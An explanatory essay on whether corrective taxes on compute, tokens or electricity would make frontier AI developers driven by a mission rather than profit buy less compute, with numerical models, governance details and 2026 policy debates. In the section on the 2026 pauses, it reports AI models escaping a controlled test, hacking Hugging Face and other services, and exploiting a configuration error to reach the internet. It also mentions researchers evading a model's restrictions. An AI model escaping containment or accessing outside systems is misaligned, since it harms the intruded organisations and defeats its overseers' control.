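# Do Corrective Taxes Work on AI Developers Who Are Not Driven by Profit?

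## What is a corrective tax on AI meant to do?

A corrective tax is set to reflect the harm an activity does to others. Its purpose is to reduce the activity by making it more expensive, and the revenue is a by-product. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who argued for such taxes in 1920 and used factory smoke as an example. Cigarette taxes work this way, and a carbon tax would too. In 2026 American economists and politicians took up the idea of taxing artificial intelligence, some to raise money and some to slow the technology down. Whether a tax can slow it depends largely on the frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable general AI models. The textbook case for the tax assumes that a firm weighs each purchase against its price, and frontier developers may not do this.

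### The logic, with numbers

A corrective tax addresses an externality, a harm that an activity does to outsiders and that the people who profit from it do not pay for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists possible externalities of AI, including higher electricity and water prices near data centres, lost jobs, cheaper cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of AI systems or someone using one to make a biological weapon. With catastrophic risks, the developer gains from a stronger model while everyone, including later generations, bears the danger. The tax depends on the marginal harm, which is the extra harm to others from one more unit of the activity.

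Suppose a developer buys compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, at $40 per unit. The first unit is worth $100 to the developer, the second $90, and each further unit $10 less than the one before. It buys seven, because the seventh is worth exactly its price. Suppose also that each unit does $20 of harm to other people. The sixth and seventh units then cost society $60 each ($40 in resources and $20 in harm) but are worth only $50 and $40 to the developer, so together they cause a net loss of $30. A tax of $20 per unit raises the developer's cost to $60. The developer then buys only five units, because the fifth is worth exactly the price plus the tax, and this avoids the $30 loss.

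Because a corrective tax is not a ban, the developer still uses five units of compute, which cause $100 of harm, and pays $100 in tax. The government also needs less information than it would for a ban or a quota. It must estimate the marginal harm, but it does not need to know what compute is worth to the developer, because the developer weighs that value against the tax. The tax works only if the developer actually makes this comparison.

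### Two measures of the response

The price response is the number of units by which quantity falls for each extra dollar of price or tax. Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price. If R is the price response, P the starting price and Q the starting quantity, the size of the elasticity is R × P/Q. The two measures can diverge, as they do when two larger developers join the one in the example and face the same $20 tax.

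| Buyer | Units at $40 | Units at $60 | Price response (units per dollar) | Elasticity (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 7 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Large developer A | 70 | 68 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Large developer B | 70 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Measured by elasticity, large developer A barely responds to the tax. Yet it gives up two units, as many as the small developer, so the tax prevents $40 of harm in each case. Large developer B has the same elasticity as the small developer but gives up twenty units, which prevents $400 of harm. Because harm depends on the number of units, the price response is the relevant figure for judging how much harm a tax prevents. Elasticity is more useful for comparing one good with another. "Price insensitivity" can mean that either measure is close to zero, and a very large buyer can have a tiny elasticity and still respond to price.

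### What to tax

There is no direct measure of harm from AI, so a legislature has to tax something it can count. Faivre and Cen say the tax base, meaning what is taxed, should be measurable, closely tied to the harm, and a quantity the payer can still reduce. Some of the proposed bases meet these conditions better than others.

A compute tax is charged on each unit of processing power bought or used, so it covers both the training of models and their later use. If it applies only to purchases, a company with its own data centres escapes it. Faivre and Cen propose taxing internal use as well. This works only as a charge per unit, rather than a percentage of the price, because a company pays no price for using its own processors. A compute tax also charges the same for an hour of processing whether it is spent on weather forecasts or on a dangerous model.

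A token tax falls on the units of text or other output that AI developers sell to users. Training involves no such sale, so the tax affects the developer only through its customers' demand. It may even encourage the use of more powerful models. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was new, the blogger Zvi considered a similar tax, a fixed charge on each request that a program sends to a model. He argued that it would favour the most powerful model available, because each request would have to be valuable enough to justify the tax. He preferred a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size, because he thought the greatest danger lies in training at too large a scale.

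Electricity is the easiest tax base to measure because utilities already meter it, and a tax on it covers training, everyday use and a company's own facilities. The tax rewards efficient chips and better cooling, which directly addresses concerns about the local grid. But electricity use is a weak proxy for frontier risk, because a more efficient chip lets a developer train the same model on less power. The bill goes to the data centre's operator, who may not be the developer, so who ultimately bears the cost (the incidence of the tax) depends on how prices and contracts adjust.

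A tax on measured risk would target the harm most directly, and its rate might depend on how a model performs in safety tests. But the risk is hard to measure. Faivre and Cen regard the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe as inherently speculative, and they warn that if good test results lowered the tax, companies could learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer. For the risks of very large models, they suggest a tax on excess profits instead, though they concede that it would not price any particular harm at the margin. A developer running at a loss would owe nothing under that tax.

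### Who wants what in 2026

Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, told the Wall Street Journal in May that half a year earlier a compute tax was discussed only in "very select circles". According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of the Journal's article, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang backs the tax because the largest AI companies do not pay in proportion to the wealth they absorb, and he wants the proceeds to go directly to ordinary people. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has a different purpose. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the new taxes, quotes him as calling a compute tax a sensible lever to consider "in order to slow down automation". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants an AI tax both to slow job losses and to pay for a jobs programme. Roll Call's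 *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren as leading a group of progressives whose plans range from taxes on tokens to an excise on the energy that data centres use.

Korinek does not currently support a compute tax. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They accept a token tax only if it falls on final consumers and exempts business customers, as a sales tax does. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, a frontier developer; the article says that the company had no input.) In their technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) reserve compute taxes mainly for a later stage in which autonomous AI systems own much of the economy's capital, and even then they advise exempting AI development, the activity that a tax meant to reduce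 frontier risk would fall on.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Korinek and Lockwood are answering a question about revenue. They rely on a theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government raising money should not tax the inputs of production, since that leaves less output to share. The theorem assumes that production harms no outsiders. When production does harm outsiders, a tax on an input can raise total welfare. Korinek and Lockwood allow for something close to this when they discuss taxes that steer inventors towards machines that help workers rather than replace them.

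The economist Albrecht (2026) takes up the corrective case in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He points out that by Pigou's own rule, an activity that benefits outsiders deserves a subsidy. Compute may be such an activity, since chipmakers learn by producing and other industries build on what AI makes possible. Albrecht does not claim to know the size of these benefits, and he distrusts arguments from externalities in either direction. Still, his argument implies that a corrective tax is justified only if the marginal harm exceeds the marginal benefit to outsiders, and nobody has a good measurement of either.

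*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives four reasons against the tax. It would slow productivity growth, drive investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide, do little to protect the tax base, and address a wave of unemployment that ITIF does not expect. The last two concern revenue and jobs, but the relocation argument also applies to a tax meant to reduce risk, since a training run is no safer in another country. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts that relocation is a significant long-term drawback but replies that data centres take years to move.

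Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who want to slow the disruption of jobs and those who want a new source of public money. This is fair to Johnson and Yang, but it leaves out people who fear catastrophe, who seem to be a minority in this debate and include Zvi and Bayesian Investor. Bayesian Investor grants Albrecht that a compute tax is wasteful by economists' usual standards, but expects that within a few years "avoiding ruin" will be a better standard than wealth. Slowing automation is also a different goal from slowing frontier development, since an employer that replaces clerks with last year's model increases automation but hardly contributes to frontier development.

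### What is in force

As of December 2026, no country or state appears to have a tax in force aimed at frontier risk. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, groups the options under data centres, chips, data, AI companies and products, automation and general tax reform. The purposes named in his summary include securing fair contributions and addressing costs to communities, layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power, but not preventing catastrophe. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026) described American policy debates as only "beginning to take shape". Two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He gave no details, and his concern was where the companies build.

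Virginia's tax on data centres is the closest thing to an AI tax now in operation. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity their data centres consume from July 2026 to the end of June 2028, including power they generate themselves. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services are exempt. The rate does not depend on whether a data centre does AI work or how risky that work is, so a data centre that stores bank records pays the same rate as one that trains a frontier model. Governor Abigail Spanberger's stated aims are for the industry to pay its fair share and not drive up costs for families, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

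The tax does give operators a reason to save power. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, estimates that a lasting cut of one megawatt would save an operator about $96,000 a year before refunds. The refunds weaken this incentive. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and returns the excess, less administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. If collections reached $800 million, operators would get back about a quarter, and the net rate would fall to about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Once collections pass $600 million, the net rate therefore falls as the industry uses more electricity, which is the reverse of what a tax meant to restrain growth would need. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Bloomberg Tax's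 *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) values that exemption at $1.6 billion in the latest fiscal year, more than two and a half times the most the state can keep from the new tax.

### Paying and carrying on

Supporters and critics of a compute tax both assume that it would reduce the activity it taxes. Johnson thinks the tax would slow automation and welcomes that, while ITIF worries that it would slow productivity. Albrecht says outright that taxing something yields less of it. But an older objection to corrective taxes, which Faivre and Cen state in its usual form, is that companies may treat the tax as a fee and continue as before, as long as paying it remains profitable. They consider this a strength as well as a weakness, because a tax is milder than a ban, but they find it especially worrying where no payment can undo the harm, and they give unsafe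 AI development as one example.

The objection can be taken further for frontier developers, which might carry on even after paying the tax stopped being profitable, because they believe their work decides the future of humanity or because investors cover their losses in the hope of dominance. But this would defeat the tax only if they kept buying the last few units, which the tax is meant to deter. In the numerical example, the developer pays the tax and carries on, but the tax still works because the developer buys five units and not the sixth and seventh.

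Three claims about developers are easily confused. The first is that they spend a great deal. A developer's spending does not show how strongly it will respond to the tax. In the table, both large developers spend $2,800 before the tax, but B then cuts its purchases by twenty units and A by only two. The second claim is that developers respond little to price, which is true of A if the response is measured by elasticity. The tax still prevents some harm in that case, but less than one might have hoped. The third and strongest claim is that developers do not respond at all and would buy seventy units at $40, $60 or $80. The tax would then raise revenue without reducing the harm. Even a rise in purchases after a tax would not establish the third claim, because purchases might have risen more without it. A developer that goes from 70 units to 90 in a boom has still responded if it would otherwise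 have bought 92.

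## Do frontier developers pursue something other than profit?

People who claim that a developer would buy the same amount of compute at any price usually argue that its leaders care about something more than money, such as a mission, a founder's conviction, prestige, or the chance to shape an event on which they think the future depends. Losses alone do not show that a developer has such a motive. A company that loses money for ten years in order to dominate a market in the eleventh is still pursuing profit. For the purposes of a tax, a developer has a motive other than profit if it would accept less profit over its whole life to get something else.

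### What they say they want

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's account of the reorganisation it completed in October 2025, says that under the new structure the company's "mission and commercial success advance together". If the two always advance together, OpenAI never has to give up profit for its mission, and an outsider cannot tell which of the two it is pursuing.

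Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale in October, states that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic also warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The inclusion of long-term interests matters because a patient profit-seeker would give up money this year but not over the life of the company.

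Such warnings are weak evidence, however, because companies list every risk they can think of before a share sale. An investor who was warned has a weaker case in court. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, on how common these long lists are. Anthropic's list is still unusually long. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026).

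Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Each holds between 241 and 246 million shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. The pledge is better evidence than a mission statement because keeping it will cost each founder about $16 billion. But it covers only how they will spend their wealth, and they still have reason to want the shares to rise. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is in a similar position. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

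The best-known statement of a founder's conviction comes from Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta. In September 2025 he said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was "higher on the other side". *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) gives his full reasoning. If a company builds data centres on the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is five years away, and it arrives in three, the company is "out of position" on what Zuckerberg expects to be the most important technology in history. Meta had just committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, including on ordinary operations and hiring. He was therefore prepared to see up to a third of it wasted.

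Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Chinese developer funded by his hedge fund. In July 2024, he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. This does not explain why he wants the chips. He spoke more directly about motive in the same interview when he said that publishing models and papers openly was more a matter of culture than of commerce, and that it earns respect.

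That is about as close as a developer comes to admitting that it wants prestige, a motive companies do not list in their filings. Liang also said that openness attracts talented people, so it may simply be a good recruiting policy. Meta made multi-million-dollar offers to recruit for its superintelligence laboratory, which suggests that researchers do not work for prestige alone. Of the four motives, prestige has the weakest evidence.

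The belief that the stakes are existential is much better documented. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and its founders write that they started the company in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. The argument is that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. This gives a developer a reason to stay at the frontier even at a loss, but only while its presence there makes the outcome safer. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a related "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

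Governments have a national version of the argument. The Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025 under the heading *Winning the Race*, referring chiefly to competition with China. Zuckerberg used the same reasoning in an August 2026 essay, which Chan and Ortutay (2026) summarise in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He wrote that, to stay ahead, the United States should build energy capacity and infrastructure faster and leave developers free to practise distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it would gain from both measures. Zuckerberg may well be sincere, but a purely commercial company in Meta's position would make the same requests.

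### Who could overrule them

A founder's motive can shape spending only if nobody with other aims can block it. Shareholders at most listed companies can vote out a board they think is wasting money, but Meta's other shareholders cannot, because Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each. These gave him about 61 per cent of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through the same kind of shares. The Straits Times recalls that Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, though it was not a shareholder vote that led the company to settle.

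At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganised, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also secured a condition that the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. These powers are strong on paper, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that the boards of the Foundation and the company had almost the same members, who largely deferred to the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests, to its board. Not For Private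 Gain, which campaigned against the reorganisation, calls it a major loss for the public in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) but accepts that the nonprofit kept its critical responsibility for safety.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders control it, rather than its ordinary shareholders. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files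 Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic will stagger its board elections over three years, a traditional defence against takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

These arrangements only free whoever is in control to act on the motives they already have. At Meta and Alphabet, that freedom could easily mean spending more than shareholders would like. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust exist to guard a public purpose, so they have better grounds to stop a training run because it is dangerous than because it is too expensive. Voting control also does not give control over money. Zuckerberg observed in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on continuing to raise funds, while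 Meta's survival did not depend on AI.

### Would a profit-seeker say the same?

Statements of purpose help to raise money and recruit staff. Anthropic counts its truth-seeking culture, in which capability and safety reinforce each other, among its core advantages. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises an interview in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that commercial success follows from safety because businesses want models they can understand and control. If he is right, a profit-seeking developer would spend heavily on safety too. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in Anthropic's filing, and expresses doubt that investors should rely on it.

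The bias can also make a company seem less committed to safety than it is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, accompanied by a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Under that plan, Anthropic is competing for customers as much as for the future of humanity. A company presents itself differently to a researcher who worries about extinction than to a pension fund, and neither version reliably shows what it would give up for safety.

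Zuckerberg's remark is weak evidence for the same reason. He was comparing two mistakes, and a profit-seeker would compare them too. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and that building late forfeits some larger profit if it comes early. If the chance of early arrival is one in four, building early is more profitable on average when the forfeited profit exceeds $600 billion. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold is $1.8 trillion. Those are enormous sums, but Zuckerberg expects the technology to enable the most "value creation in history". In *Zuckerberg*, an article for Sherwood News, Molla also quotes him as saying that the risk "for a company like Meta" is being too cautious. That qualification suggests he was thinking about Meta's competitive position rather than seeking superintelligence at any cost.

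Developers who seek profit and developers who want to build superintelligence for its own sake behave differently only when the two goals call for different decisions. Suppose superintelligence looked as achievable as ever, but competition was about to push its price down to the cost of running it, so that no developer could expect to earn much. A profit-seeker would then cut back, while a founder who wanted to build superintelligence for its own sake would continue until the money ran out. A company's internal forecasts would be the best evidence of its motive. If the board approved a data centre that it expected never to recover its cost, even counting what the company would learn from it and what a rival might otherwise gain, the decision would be hard to explain by profit.

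Nothing like this has happened in public, because the market has been growing too fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. When revenue grows that fast, a developer driven by a mission and one driven by profit would both buy more compute.

### The pauses of 2026

A developer can also show a motive other than profit by slowing down. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI says that it immediately paused some use of its frontier models in its research clusters, including runs in which a model could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it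 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs of this kind were still on hold at that point, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI did not quantify the loss but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found several, including routes from their closed environments to the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

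Anthropic's main examples concern how it releases models. In the spring it restricted the full version of its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, because the model had rapidly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. In June it released a public model, Fable 5, and kept the corresponding Mythos 5 restricted. Days later it switched both off for everyone, after the Trump administration cited national security and ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the order followed conversations between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, whose researchers had evaded some of Fable's restrictions. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so in this case an investor's warning helped to slow the company down.

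The June withdrawal provides almost no evidence of Anthropic's motives, since the company was responding to a government order. OpenAI's two training pauses may reflect concern for safety, but they do not prove it, because each followed a breach that would have given even a company that cared only about profit good reason to stop. OpenAI's agents had entered other companies' systems, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Any of them that suffered losses might sue. Anthropic also warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business.

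OpenAI disputes part of this. In August it told reporters that the breach was only part of the reason for the new measures, and that it was raising its standards more generally because its models were becoming more powerful. Delaware's condition may also have mattered, since it bars directors from weighing shareholders' returns against safety. But that condition is a legal constraint, which directors can follow without sharing the mission.

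Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is the best evidence of the group. The company held back a product before the June order and gave up sales by doing so. But the restriction could also have had a commercial motive, because a wave of attacks using Mythos would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and invited regulation. A long pause while rivals pressed ahead, with no breach or order before it, would be stronger evidence. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic does not intend to slow the frontier by itself. It will admit outside evaluators, but it wants the rest to happen across the industry. In a promise that has yet to be tested, Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and would not bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise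 on AI safety after record IPO*.

Whatever the mix of reasons, OpenAI cut back its training without any rise in the price of compute. This suggests that a mission does not always push a developer to buy more compute. Anthropic is at the frontier because it believes the stakes are existential, and that belief would be an equally good reason to stop if its own models began to look uncontrollable. A developer with a mission may therefore buy less compute than a profit-seeker would in some circumstances and more in others.

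## Does a motive other than profit weaken the response to a tax?

A mission may sometimes lead a developer to buy less compute than profit alone would justify, but the objection to the tax is about developers that buy more. Such a developer buys a lot of compute because it values compute highly, but that doesn't imply it would buy just as much at a higher price.

### A bigger buyer, the same cut

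Let x units of compute be worth ax − bx²/2 dollars to a developer. Here a is the value of the first unit and b is the drop in value with each further unit, so the next unit is always worth a − bx. The developer buys until that value has fallen to the full cost, which is the price p plus the tax t. Setting a − bx equal to p + t gives:

x = (a − p − t)/b

Suppose the price is $20 and b is 1. A profit-led developer with a = 100 buys 80 units, and a $10 tax cuts that to 70. A mission-led developer has the same customers and technology, but its leaders would pay an extra $300 per unit because they think each unit brings their goal closer. Its a is 400, so it buys 380 units before the tax and 370 after. Both developers buy ten fewer units because the price response, 1/b, does not depend on a. The extra $300 makes the mission-led developer buy much more, but it is the same before and after the tax,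 so it doesn't change the size of the cut.

In percentages, the profit-led developer cuts its purchases by 12.5 per cent and the mission-led one by only 2.6 per cent.

Research on nonprofits supports this. *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) describes a model by Lakdawalla and Philipson in which the head of a nonprofit values output for its own sake. The nonprofit then behaves like a profit-seeking firm with lower costs. In the example, the mission works like a subsidy of $300 a unit, and a subsidised buyer still has reason to care about another $10. Malani and colleagues conclude that an altruistic nonprofit wants more of every input than a profit-seeking firm would, but that it is unclear whether its demand curve has a different shape. The objection to the tax holds only if the shape differs, because a buyer that wants more at every price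 can be just as responsive to a price increase.

The result depends on how the motive changes the value a developer places on compute. The mission-led developer adds a fixed bonus to the value of each unit. A founder might instead care less about money, and be willing to give up four dollars for something a profit-seeker values at one. That multiplies the whole value of compute by four, so a is 400 and b is 4.

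| Developer | a | b | Units at $20 | Units at $30 | Fall in units | Fall (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-led | 100 | 1 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Mission-led | 400 | 1 | 380 | 370 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Cares less about money | 400 | 4 | 95 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Here the motive weakens the response, measured in units, to a quarter of what it was. The response would disappear only if the founder did not care about money at all. But indifference to money does not produce a very large buyer in this example. The third developer buys 95 units, not 380, because the hundredth unit is useless to it, as it is to the profit-led developer. If a developer buys several times as much as profit would justify, a bonus on each unit is the more likely explanation, and that kind of motive does not change the response to price.

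### When to count units and when to count percentages

The number of units cut is a good measure for harms such as strain on the grid, because a chip draws the same power whoever owns it. The percentage cut matters more when the harm comes from how capable the models are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race each other and buy compute at a common price. It assumes that performance follows a power law, so one per cent more compute always raises performance by the same percentage. In its illustration, performance grows with the square root of compute, so doubling performance takes four times as much compute. By that formula, the tax lowers the profit-led developer's performance by 6.5 per cent and the mission-led developer's by only 1.3 per cent. The mission-led developer's ten-unit cut would therefore do less for a government worried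 about very capable models.

A tax that cuts compute by a respectable amount may also delay AI progress very little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if developers put half their compute into research. Halving that share adds only about four months, because compute keeps doubling every six months and a developer that slows down reaches each later stage with more of it. If the whole cut fell on research, Gan's formula would give a delay of about three weeks for a 12.5 per cent reduction in research compute and less than five days for a 2.6 per cent reduction. These inputs are illustrative, and a tax that lasted for years might also slow the growth of compute, which would lengthen the delay.

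### Organisations that want to be large

Some organisations use their surplus to grow instead of paying it out. In the altruism model that Malani and colleagues describe, the nonprofit must break even and puts everything it earns into output, which makes its supply more elastic than a profit-seeking firm's. In the running example, the profit-led developer facing a price of $20 a unit stops at 80 units with a surplus of $3,200. If it spent the whole surplus on more compute, it would reach 160 units. The $10 tax would then reduce its purchases to 140 units, a cut of 20 instead of 10. A developer that breaks even buys until the average value of its units equals their full cost. That average falls only half as fast as the value of the next unit, so the developer has to cut twice as many units to cover the same tax.

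Malani and colleagues judge, with many caveats, that altruism fits the available evidence better than the other theories they review, though nearly all of that evidence comes from health care. One rival theory, by Pauly and Redisch, treats the nonprofit hospital as a doctors' cooperative. The doctors share the hospital's net income equally and admit a colleague only if this raises the average, so the going wage for doctors does not affect how many they admit. By analogy, a laboratory run by its senior researchers for their own benefit might not respond to a tax on researchers' pay. But the cooperative buys machines just as a profit-seeking hospital does, until the last one earns only its rental price. Compute is much more like the machines than the doctors, so such a laboratory would probably still respond to a tax on compute.

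Economists had a similar argument about large companies in the 1950s, which Chirat (2020) reconstructs from archives in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*. John Kenneth Galbraith held that big firms with few competitors do not maximise profit and are relatively immune to monetary and fiscal policy. William Baumol agreed that these firms do not maximise profit, but he disagreed that this makes them relatively immune. He thought they care most about sales, which higher costs would hurt. He later modelled a firm that maximises revenue while keeping profit above some minimum.

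Either man can be right, depending on how much profit the firm can spare. Suppose the value of compute in the profit-led example is the revenue it brings in. Revenue then peaks at 100 units, and a sales-maximising developer buys that many and earns $3,000 in profit. After the $10 tax, 100 units would leave it with $2,000. If it must earn at least $2,400, it has to cut its purchases by 20 units to 80, twice the profit-led developer's cut. If $1,500 is enough, it still buys 100 units despite the tax. Baumol noted that such a firm has unclaimed profits to draw on when its costs rise.

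Glaeser (2002) argues in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that a rich nonprofit can indulge the preferences of its managers and leading staff, while one whose costs have risen has to pay more attention to its customers. A large enough tax could therefore leave a developer less free to act on its mission. The developer may adjust slowly, however, since Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (cited in Glaeser) found that nonprofits react more slowly than for-profit competitors when demand falls.

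### A developer that spends whatever it has

A developer may not weigh value against price at all. It may simply raise a sum of money and buy all the compute it can. With a budget of B dollars it buys:

x = B/(p + t)

A developer that spends its whole $1,000 budget on compute can buy 50 units at $20 each. A tax of $10 per unit raises the full cost to $30 and reduces the purchase to 33.3 units. The elasticity with respect to the full cost is −1. The developer still spends $1,000, of which $333 now goes to the government. Anyone who looked only at its spending would see no response, even though it bought a third less compute.

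The economist Gary Becker made the general argument in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962). He imagined a household that chooses at random among the combinations of goods it can afford. When the price of one good rises, the household can afford fewer combinations that contain a lot of it, so on average it buys less. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) restates this algebraically. If a household spends a random share of its income on a good, its average purchase is the average share times income, divided by the price. In Becker's case, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the average is one half. Peck shows that demand also slopes downward for any other pattern of random choice, provided the average share is strictly between 0 and 1. This is the same formula as the developer's, with B as the average amount spent. A founder who acts on conviction,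 vanity or whim will still buy less compute at a higher price if the money is limited.

Becker did not apply this argument to firms. Shalizi (2018) explains in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* that Becker denied that producers have budget constraints and relied instead on the fact that they cannot run losses forever. Shalizi objects that many small businesses do have budget constraints. A developer with a fixed sum from investors resembles Becker's household more than his firm, but if investors provide more money after a tax, the developer's purchases need not fall.

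Becker's argument is also limited to cases where a higher price directly reduces what a person can buy, as Marcus Shera points out on the economics website Econlib. It does not cover a penalty that the person has to foresee. In Shera's example, a pedestrian who chose at random whether to give a mugger his wallet would not be moved by the threat of being shot. A tax collected when the developer buys compute meets Shera's condition, but a fine that arrives years later would deter only a developer that looks ahead.

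A developer with a strong motive is more likely to be limited by its budget. At $20 a unit, the mission-led developer would like 380 units, which would cost $7,600. If it has only $1,000, it stops at 50 units, although the next one would be worth $350 to it. The strength of its motive then no longer affects how much it buys. The tax reduces its purchases by 16.7 units, compared with ten if its budget were not a limit.

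### Competing for rank

Prestige depends on rank, so a developer's gain from more compute depends on how much its rivals have. A common model is a contest in which each developer's chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of all the compute the contestants buy. Gordon Tullock introduced this form, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a version of it as its leading example of competition between AI firms.

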